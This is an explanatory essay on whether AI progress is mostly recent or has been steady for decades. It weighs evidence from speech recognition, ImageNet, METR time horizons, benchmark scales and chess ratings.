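# Whether AI progress is mostly recent or has been steady for decades

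## What it means to date AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or driving a car. The field got its name in the mid-1950s. People who forecast AI's future also disagree about its past. Some think it hardly worked until a few years ago, while others see gains that built up over decades.

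Benjamin Todd wrote that "Before 2011, AI was famously dead" in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours on whether AI could soon match people at almost all knowledge work. The standard reply, that AI was already making progress by then, predates the article. In October 2005, a subscriber called pharos replied to a thread on a futurists' mailing list, *Any progress towards AI at all?* (2005), with that day's New York Times report that five driverless vehicles had finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. Two years later, robot cars drove through mock city traffic. Someone who believes progress has been steady can fairly cite these results against Todd's claim.

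Both sides can find support in that newspaper report. Its reporter called the race the "re-emergence" of a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered", and Todd says something similar about a slightly later date. But John McCarthy, who had coined the field's name half a century earlier, told the paper that AI "has continued all along". The reporter attributed the robots' success largely to a shift from logic and rules towards probability and statistics.

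### Three meanings of "mostly recent"

Someone who says that AI progress is mostly recent may mean that more than half of the ability gained since some starting date arrived in the last few years. They may instead mean that systems now gain more ability per year than they used to, or that today's systems work on a different principle from those of 1985 or 2005. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one often does little to support another.

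If a quantity had doubled every two years since 1956, its percentage growth would be the same in every decade. Yet each doubling would add an amount equal to the quantity's previous value (going from 4 to 8 adds 4), so an observer in 1976 could truthfully say that more than half of the total gain had come in the last two years, and so could an observer in 1996. Most of the gain in such a series is recent at every date, so that fact doesn't show that the present is unusual.

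Claims about rates don't have to mention shares. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A new method may also leave the pace unchanged, only continuing an old trend after earlier methods have stopped producing gains. Methods are also hard to date. Todd traces deep learning to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that succeeded once there was enough data and computing power, so one can date it by the ideas or by their success about thirty years later.

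None of this settles how soon human-level AI will come, meaning AI that can do about everything a person can. Someone can believe that nearly all progress came after 2012 and still expect it to stall next year, or see seventy years of steady gains and think human-level AI is close.

### Capability, inputs and commercial use

Speech recognition shows how one technology can have several dates. *Between the Booms*, a history in Communications of the ACM of AI's unfashionable years, follows a group at IBM that began work in the 1970s. While other researchers were trying to write down the rules of language, the IBM group had a program estimate from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another, and use those odds to guess what a speaker had said. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on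 each sentence. By the end of the 1990s home computers could take dictation. In 2011 Apple put the same basic approach into its phones as part of the Siri assistant.

The capability, meaning what a system can do as judged by its results, was largely there in 1984. Over the next fifteen years, the biggest change was that computing power became far cheaper. Computing power is an input, one of the resources that produce capability, along with data, algorithms, researchers and money. Mass commercial use came later still. A person who first met the technology on a phone would naturally date it to 2011, but that is a date for its use. Organisations also differed on whether to call the work AI. The American defence research agency ARPA had classed its own speech programme as AI, while IBM did not think of this work as AI.

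Attention and funding are poor guides to when AI progressed. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, but in those years dictation software went on sale in shops and a Bell Labs system began reading the digits on bank cheques. A history based on funding and headlines would miss some of this work, though two successes do not show that the field as a whole was advancing as fast then as it did later.

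### The main terms and a short chronology

Early AI was mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote explicit rules and the machine applied logic to them. This was hard to do for language, for example. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. A program can tell them apart by rule only if someone has told it that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. In machine learning, a program improves from data instead of following only hand-written rules. IBM's speech recogniser was an early success of machine learning.

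Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, loosely modelled on connections between brain cells, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures a resource used to build a system. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems, are meant to measure capability.

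The outline below follows IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* and Communications of the ACM for the decades before language models, and mainly follows Todd for the years since.

| Period | Leading approach | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1969 | Rules and logic, with some early neural networks | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches the field (1956); Frank Rosenblatt builds the perceptron, a simple neural network |
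| 1970s | Rules and logic | Governments cut funding in the first "AI winter"; IBM begins its speech work |
| 1980s | Expert systems, which encode a profession's knowledge as rules | Companies invest heavily until the market crashes; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish a way to train networks with several layers (1986) |
| 1990s | Probability and statistics | Funding stays scarce; machines read cheques and take dictation |
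| 2000–2011 | Statistical learning on data from the web | Driverless vehicles finish the desert race (2005); IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) |
| 2012–2019 | Deep learning | The network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest (2012); programs beat champions at Go and *StarCraft II* |
| 2020–2023 | Large language models, which learn by predicting text | Researchers relate performance to training compute in "scaling laws"; OpenAI releases GPT-4 (March 2023) |
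| 2024–2026 | Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering | OpenAI's o1 roughly equals PhD holders on hard science questions (2024); models complete software tasks that take people hours |

The middle column lists more than one date that a claim about methods could refer to. In language processing, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules by about 1992, two decades before deep networks displaced the older statistical techniques.

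### One gain, counted two ways

Claims about shares or rates of progress need numbers, and the choice of scale can decide the answer. The time horizon is a good example because its unit, time, is familiar. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

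The procedure, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. METR pays experienced professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable timing it uses expert estimates. It then runs the model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the measurement of AI, writes the curve as

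P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, α sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero, so the model should succeed 50% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the test tasks are tidier than most paid work and the human times are those of a newcomer without background knowledge of the project. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,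 and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and two Claude models from Anthropic are enough for the arithmetic. All three appear in the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Gain since previous row | Doublings since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | 56.5 minutes | 4.1 |
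| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | 260 minutes | 2.4 |

The last nine months make up about 28% of the period. On a linear scale, where equal steps are equal amounts, they account for 260 of the 316.5 minutes gained, or about 82%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, they account for 2.4 of the 6.5 doublings, or about 37%. Progress in those months was about twelve times as fast as in the two years before if measured in minutes, but about one and a half times as fast if measured in doublings. So one reader of the table can say that nearly all the progress was recent, and another that it was fairly steady and sped up somewhat towards the end.

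The error bars matter more to the second reader. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, and the other two values were correct, the last nine months would still account for 66% of the minutes gained but only 27% of the doublings. That is slightly less than their share of the time, so the doublings would no longer show a speedup. The measurement is also weakest at the long end of the scale, where the recent gain lies, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

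The starting point also matters, but only when progress is counted in doublings. If the count began with a hypothetical ancestor of GPT-4 that had a horizon of one second, the last nine months would still account for about 81% of the minutes gained, because one second and 3.5 minutes are both tiny compared with 320 minutes. The nine months' share of the doublings would fall from 37% to 17%, because getting from one second to 3.5 minutes takalmost eight doublings. The count can't begin with a system that has no ability at all, because its horizon would be zero, and doubling zero gives zero. "Most of the progress since the beginning" therefore has no meaning on a logarithmic scale unless the beginning is specified.

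### Why neither count is simply correct

Lewis argues that no scale currently exists that measures how fast capability really grew. Comparing the sizes of two advances requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount more, as with degrees Celsius. Saying that something is twice as great requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, but the comparison makes sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero. Minutes meet both requirements as a measure of time, but how they relate to ability is unknown. Sprinting speed also has a sound unit, but doubling a footballer's speed does not make them twice as good at football.

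Lewis uses METR's own results to argue against the linear count. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes (slightly below January's figure, after METR corrected an error in its analysis in March 2026) and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. If a minute of horizon always represents the same amount of capability, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers through Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. He admits that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that estimates are imprecise for horizons that long, but the same problem appears at shorter horizons, where by the same measure the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about thirty times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

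One argument for the logarithmic count comes from how long people take to do tasks. Studies find that human response times vary by multiples, and that a less able person tends to need a constant multiple of an abler person's time. METR found that its own engineers did certain tasks about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do them. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, then each doubling of the horizon is roughly an equal step in ability, and the steep curve in minutes reflects how human working time grows with difficulty more than how AI improves.

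This is plausible, but it does not settle the question. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so for some economic purposes a system that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. The evidence for this is thin so far. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers went from a loss of about 20% with AI help to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. METR also found that an exponential curve fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, but this describes how horizons grew and does not measure the value of longer ones.

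Benchmark percentages have a zero and a maximum, but the people who choose the questions determine, usually without meaning to, how much ability separates one score from another. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematical problems. If a new model solves 60 more problems than the last one, its score rises 20 points whether its mathematics improved across the board or it learned a single trick that solves 60 similar problems. Scores are even less informative at the ends of the scale, because a model that scores zero may still have some ability and a model close to 100% has little room to show more.

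Progress on METR's tasks looks much more dramatic when plotted as a horizon in minutes than as the percentage of tasks completed, even for the same models. Lewis plotted the percentage for each model and found that a gain of about six points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. The percentages rose in a roughly straight line until 2024 and in a steeper straight line after that.

Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players, are better behaved. The gap between two ratings fixes the expected result:

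P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Here S_A and S_B are the players' ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, whoever the players are, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The Forum essay counts both Elo ratings and time horizons among the more trustworthy units for this reason. But the formula still leaves a choice between measuring progress by rating and measuring it by odds. If a player starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points twice, the two steps in rating are equal, while the odds of beating that opponent go from even to ten to one and then to a hundred to one. The odds are also specific to an opponent and a game. The best chess engines never lose to a human, yet nobody concludes that they are infinitely better at chess. Outside games, there is often no opponent.

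The research group Epoch AI also pools many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The calculation resembles METR's. It uses a logistic curve to convert the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score on that benchmark. Lewis accepts that the index ranks models sensibly, but he objects that the assumed shape of the curve fixes the distances between them, much as convention fixes the spacing of IQ scores. The zero point is certainly arbitrary, since Epoch first put GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing how it set the scale, at 150.

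Some claims about AI progress can be made without a common unit of capability. A model that does better than another on nearly every test is very probably more capable, even if we can't say by how much. A claim about rates can still be true or false if its scale is specified, as it is in "time horizons doubled faster after 2024 than before" but not in "AI sped up." Lewis prefers economic quantities where they exist, because money at least measures what people will pay, though sales can trail capability by many years, as they did with dictation. Dated achievements, such as a vehicle finishing the desert course in 2005, can be verified without any scale, but how much they should count against the things no machine could yet do remains open.

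## The case that most progress is recent

Todd calls AI before 2011 "famously dead" and writes that systems since then have repeatedly gone "from total incompetence to greater-than-human performance" within a couple of years.

Most of Todd's examples date from 2019 or later. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly. Todd also cites GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but other people can't, even after half an hour with Google. GPT-4 did slightly better than chance on it in 2023, and o1 scored 70% in 2024.

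Several researchers who built deep learning describe the period similarly. VentureBeat interviewed them in 2022, ten years after the contest result that made their approach famous. Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 helped popularise the standard way of training neural networks, said the decade had brought success "beyond my wildest dreams". LeCun called the progress of the previous four or five years astonishing.

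Someone can accept that AI had real successes in the 1990s and still think most progress is recent. On this view, the older methods were producing few further gains by about 2010, and within a few years deep networks outperformed systems built on decades of specialised engineering. Image and speech recognition are good tests of this because both have scores from before and after the switch to deep networks.

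### Image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories, and then ran the program on new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld.

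A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a ball and a sofa, so a program that answers "sofa" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories per photograph, and counted an error only if the correct label was not among the five. The top-5 error is the share of photographs on which that happens:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

N is the number of photographs, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if the program's j-th answer for photograph i matches the label and 1 otherwise. The minimum over the five answers is 0 if any of them is right. A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%.

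The 2010 and 2011 winners used machine learning only for the last step. Engineers first designed ways to summarise the edges and textures in small patches of an image, and the program then learned which summaries went with which category. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, from the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million adjustable numbers that learned directly from the colour values of the pixels.

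With the same training data as its rivals, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% in the 2012 contest, almost ten points below the 26.2% of the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The usually quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version that the Toronto team trained with extra photographs. Chance can't explain a gap of almost ten points, since the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals extend less than half a point either side of each score.

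The table below adds the later winners, with the figures for 2015 and 2017 from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of the previous winner's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox (hand-designed features) | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
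| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

AlexNet brought the largest fall in percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of the remaining errors, so 2012 was the start of a run of rapid improvements rather than a single jump. Most entries used deep networks by 2013, and Hinton told VentureBeat that nearly all computer vision research had switched by then. The Xerox group that won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% used its older approach again in 2012 and scored 27.1%, which suggests that hand-designed features had little room left to improve. However, the organisers had changed some categories between the two years, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

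A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, so ResNet passed the human score in 2015. The organisers retired the classification contest two years later.

The contest provides much weaker evidence about the years before 2012. It began in 2010, so it recorded only one year-on-year change under the old methods, which is too little to show that image recognition had stalled. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that no one entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. The sudden improvement in 2012 may therefore partly reflect when the Toronto group decided to compete. Progress was also slower on a harder version of the task, in which the program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. The winning error rate on that version fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 25.3% in 2014, while the error rate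 for naming alone fell by almost three quarters.

### Speech recognition and translation

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Since the 1990s a standard test has been Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic.

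Several people thought speech recognition had stopped improving in the 2000s. In a 2010 obituary for the field, which Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quoted at length, the writer Robert Fortner said accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at a level far below that of people. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called his post "poorly informed", but mainly objected that he had set the standard too high. But slides from Microsoft (2013) made much the same claim about the stall, crediting the company's researchers with cutting the error rate from about 23% to below 15% after more than ten years without improvement.

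The system behind that cut was a hybrid of a deep network and a hidden Markov model. A conventional recogniser splits the sound into very short slices. One statistical model scores how well each slice fits each possible fragment of a speech sound, and the hidden Markov model finds the most likely sequence of fragments. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports results from four research groups that replaced the first model with a deep network and kept the second. On one set of telephone conversations, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

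The break looks smaller against a stronger conventional system reported in the same article. The conventional system in that comparison had learned from 309 hours of speech. A more elaborate one, trained on about 2,000 hours, scored 18.6%, practically the same as the deep network. On a second Switchboard test, the smaller conventional system scored 23.6%, the deep network 16.1% and the larger conventional system 17.1%. Microsoft's starting point of "about 23%" is close to the score of the smaller conventional system, which was not the best that older methods could do. The deep network's main advantage at this stage was that it needed less than a sixth of the data.

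The improvement also varied a great deal between tasks. The network cut the error rate of Google's voice input by 23%. It cut the rate from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos, and from 18.8% to 17.5% on television and radio news.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer series of Switchboard error rates: 43% for 1995, 19.3% for 2000, 15.2% for 2004 and 8.0% for IBM's own deep-learning system. The scores come from different evaluations, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a fall from 19.3% to 15.2% does not fit the claim that progress stopped in 2001. IBM's researchers describe 2004 as the high point of the older methods, which would make the stall about seven years long, not ten or more.

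In 2016 Microsoft brought the error rate on Switchboard down to 5.8%. The error rate had fallen by 37 points since 1995, and about 28 of those points, or three quarters, had come by 2004. Measured in halvings of the error rate, progress was split about evenly, with 1.5 of the 2.9 halvings achieved by 2004. By either measure, at least half of the progress on this test came before deep networks, in less than half of the time. Neural networks did restart a stalled field, but speech recognition is weak support for the claim that most progress is recent.

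The end of the series is also disputed. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers, who had a 5.9% error rate on the same Switchboard recordings. IBM researchers then ran their own test and measured a human error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, they measured 6.8%, where Microsoft had measured 11.3%. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet reached parity on Switchboard, and they called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also cited an older estimate of human error that is lower still, at about 4%. Microsoft's researchers conceded in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017)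 that the human error rate is not a fixed benchmark.

Machine translation followed a few years later. Hinton told VentureBeat that neural networks made great strides in translation in 2014, and that he had expected this to take many more years. Google began switching its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Hinton's surprise is some evidence that progress was sudden, but weaker evidence than a series of scores, because it depends on what he expected beforehand.

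### One system for many kinds of work

The argument from generality is probably the best reason to date most progress to the 2020s. AlexNet was built to assign photographs one of 1,000 labels, and Microsoft's speech recogniser to transcribe speech. For each new task, researchers had to collect new examples and train a new network. A single language model can translate a letter, find a bug in a program, explain a tax form and solve a physics problem, without its developers having to build a separate system for each.

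The breadth comes from the training task. Text from all over the internet includes translations, computer code, exam questions with answers, recipes and legal advice. To predict the next word well in each of these, a network has to learn some of the skill that went into writing it. Todd adds that a second round of training, in which people rate the model's answers, made this knowledge usable. He says GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. It could also solve the Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which many researchers in the 2010s considered a test of real understanding.

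How close AI is to human level depends partly on how general it is. A thousand programs that each do one thing very well may still be unable to do most human work, because most jobs mix many small tasks that nobody has collected data for. On this view, the chess programs and speech recognisers of earlier decades contributed little to progress toward human-level AI, however good they were.

The argument is awkward for people who date progress to 2012, because AlexNet was as narrow as the programs it replaced. If narrow systems count for little, so does AlexNet, and the turning point moves to about 2020. AlexNet matters a great deal if narrow systems do count, but so does the speech recogniser that IBM built with older methods in 2004.

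Methods became general before language models made individual systems general. Hidden Markov models and related statistical techniques served for many languages and several kinds of data. Hinton and colleagues report that a training recipe developed for voice search on mobile phones worked on Switchboard without any changes. Language models went further because the trained system itself, and not only the recipe, carries over to new tasks. The size of that step depends partly on how finely one divides tasks, since the same model could be said to do hundreds of them or many thousands.

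Some critics deny that any of this brought human-level AI much closer. The linguist Emily Bender told VentureBeat in 2022 that she would grant "some qualitative breakthroughs" in labelling images, but that anything grander was hype. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder does not necessarily reach the moon. Ten years later he still saw little progress on reasoning or on understanding cause and effect. His objection is serious in principle, because steady gains on tests need not lead to general intelligence. But his description of reasoning no longer fits, given the mathematics results of the last two years.

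### How quickly recent benchmarks fell

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated.

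These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version of FrontierMath, which corrected errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A faulty problem can make a correct solution look wrong, so the early models may have been slightly better than their scores. But even if all seven problems that Epoch removed had been unsolvable, a model that solved 5% of the original set would have solved only about 6% of the rest, so the corrections can't account for a rise to 97.6%.

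ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading AI models around the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

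OpenAI prefers to cite a score of 99.9% from the same day. The scores differ because the foundation used two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls, for instance, what the model sees of its earlier moves. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower score can be compared with those from March and July. The higher score is closer to how companies sell their models, but it combines improvements in the model with improvements in the software made for it.

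| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 43% error (1995) | 5.8% error (2016) | 21 years |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 28.2% error (2010) | 3.57% error (2015) | 5 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% solved (July 2025) | 97.6% solved (September 2026, corrected set) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026, Standard harness) | 6 months |

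The same model produced both of the latest scores, which fits the argument from generality. But the shrinking intervals are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look, because the four tests differ in difficulty and their later scores do not all mark the same level of success. How quickly models reach high scores on a test also depends on how far beyond the models of the day its designers set it. Determining whether the pace rose after 2023 requires series that follow many models on a common scale.

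### Where people build benchmarks

Few people build or maintain tests on which every program scores zero for twenty years, because such tests are of little use to researchers. They prefer tasks on which some method has begun to work or soon might. A history of AI that relies on benchmarks will therefore include many fields that progressed quickly after the test appeared and few that made no progress.

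Switchboard shows how this can give a misleading picture of progress. According to the IBM researchers who disputed Microsoft's claim, nearly all the conversational speech available for training resembled Switchboard, in which strangers talk about a set topic. The systems did much worse on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's best system had an error rate of 11.0% on those calls, compared with 5.8% on calls between strangers. Progress was fastest on the kind of speech researchers had collected, and the standard test used the same kind.

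Defenders of the recent view have a good reply that ImageNet's creators can't have designed the contest around deep networks' strengths if nobody entered one for the first two years. Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2006, and she told VentureBeat that hardly anybody supported the idea at the time. ARC-AGI-3 is an even clearer case. Models beat it within months, but it was hardly chosen because it was easy for machines, since at its release people could solve every environment and the best models could solve almost none.

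The objection is weaker against comparisons within one test than against comparisons between tests. AlexNet and the Tokyo team's program were tested on the same photographs in the same year, so the choice of test can't explain why AlexNet's error rate was ten points lower. The objection is stronger against comparisons of the lifetimes of different tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 included 97.5% on the first version of its test and 30.16% on the third. Whether the model seemed nearly perfect or far from it depended on which version was used.

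### Ingredients without results

A field can look inactive while researchers do the work that later revives it. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, have said that most computer-vision researchers had "largely forsaken" the kind of network behind AlexNet until 2012. Yet they and a few colleagues had worked on such networks for decades. Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* dates the idea of using neural networks for speech to the 1980s. In it, Microsoft researcher Dong Yu explained that commercial products did not use them because other methods performed better. Hinton and colleagues attribute this to the computers and training methods of the time, neither of which could handle many layers and large amounts of data.

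In the same article, Hinton and his co-authors acknowledge a reason not to credit deep learning with nearly everything. They write that the biggest single advance in speech recognition came almost four decades earlier, when researchers found a way to train hidden Markov models from data. Their own system still relied on such a model.

Someone who holds the recent view can answer that developing the ingredients of a capability is different from having the capability. The later success of neural networks did not make them any better at recognising speech twenty years earlier, when they lost to other methods. Programs still mislabelled photographs in 2010, regardless of what Li and Hinton were working on. This answer is right if the question is when machines became able to do something. Todd's account depends on it, since he dates deep learning from when it succeeded rather than from when its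 ideas appeared.

The history of speech recognition is less helpful to someone who wants to use the past to judge the present. In the 1990s Levinson, in *Speech recognition technology*, disagreed with colleagues who expected small improvements to bring machines up to human level. He thought the field needed a revolution in thinking and more basic research. Small improvements did bring large gains over the next decade, and progress stalled only afterwards. When Fortner wrote his obituary for speech recognition in 2010, he had some reason to, given the error rates on the well-known tests. But in 2009 deep networks had already begun to succeed on TIMIT, a small speech-sound recognition test that few people outside the field followed.

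## The case for steady progress over decades

Establishing a rate of progress requires measuring the same kind of performance repeatedly, so a few successes, such as the driverless vehicles of 2005 and 2007, aren't enough. Chess programs have ratings that go back to the 1960s, and researchers have timed some kinds of mathematical software over several decades. These programs mostly kept improving up to 2011, which one wouldn't expect if AI had been dead before then.

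### Six kinds of program

Katja Grace gathered records of this kind in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. She wanted to know how software usually improves, to help estimate how quickly an advanced AI might improve its own software. She used competition results, rating lists, record tables and software companies' own tests. Where she could, she separated the gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster computers.

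| Domain | Pace of improvement, according to Grace |
|---|---|
| Logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess, about one handicap stone a year in Go |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grows by about 5.5 digits a year |
| Physics simulations | Large speedups, about half of them due to hardware |
| Planning and scheduling (operations research) | Speed roughly doubles each year on some problems, with less consistent gains on others |
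| Machine learning | "Steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks |

Grace concluded that algorithms had typically contributed between 50% and 100% as much to the gains as hardware had. In one set of planning problems, algorithms accounted for a 3,300-fold speedup and hardware for a 1,600-fold one. Her records suggest that programmers kept finding better methods, rather than relying almost entirely on faster chips, through the years when AI was unfashionable.

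She also warned that her sample probably overstates the field's progress. The physics figures come from a report that argued for more spending on simulations, and some planning problems attracted notice because programs had become so much better at them. Easily measured performance may also improve faster than other kinds. She trusted competitions more, because their organisers choose the tests before they know the results.

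The satisfiability competitions are a good example, and progress there was uneven. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best solving time fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Problems that had taken over 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, and those that had taken under a second by 9%. (Over the whole period her tables give reductions of 12% to 29% a year, depending on the type of problem, which mostly exceed the 5–15% in her summary.)

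### Chess and Go

In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best chess programs had gained about 40 Elo points a year since 1960. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other on standard hardware, has published ratings since the 1980s. The leading program on its list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. At that rate, the Elo formula predicts that each year's best program would only slightly outplay the previous year's, scoring about 57%, but would score about 95% against the best program from ten years earlier.

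*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies past trends in technology, looks for sudden jumps in the same record. It measures each jump by the number of years of ordinary progress it equals, and finds none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The one smaller jump it considers notable, worth four years, came in 2008, when the SSDF moved to faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program's rating rose by 120 points at the time, probably because of the hardware. But Grace found that two other lists also recorded a large jump around then without changing their hardware, so Rybka was a real advance.

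The SSDF's top ratings for chess programs have followed a straight line since the 1980s, and the highest had reached 3,586 by 2024, according to an article by Adrien (2024) for the site Techno-Science. The top ratings hardly moved from 2008 until Grace wrote in 2013, so anyone judging by those five years alone would have concluded that computer chess had stalled. Deep learning did not noticeably change the long-term trend when it came to chess. LC0, a neural-network program, and Stockfish, which relies more on fast search, were four points apart at the top of the list.

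These accounts of chess since the 1980s all depend on the SSDF, so they do not confirm one another. Grace and AI Impacts both used Wikipedia's copy of its list. Our World in Data's *computer chess ability* (2024) has ratings for 1985 to 2019 that its staff copied by hand from a Chess.com video, which had taken them from the SSDF.

Hardware seems to account for about half of the progress in chess, though estimates vary a lot. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other at different search depths. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A program needs to be about six times as fast to search one level deeper, so 200 points per level is nearly 80 points per doubling of speed. Software also improved, and on equal hardware a later version of Rybka rated about 200 points above the version that led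 the field in 2006.

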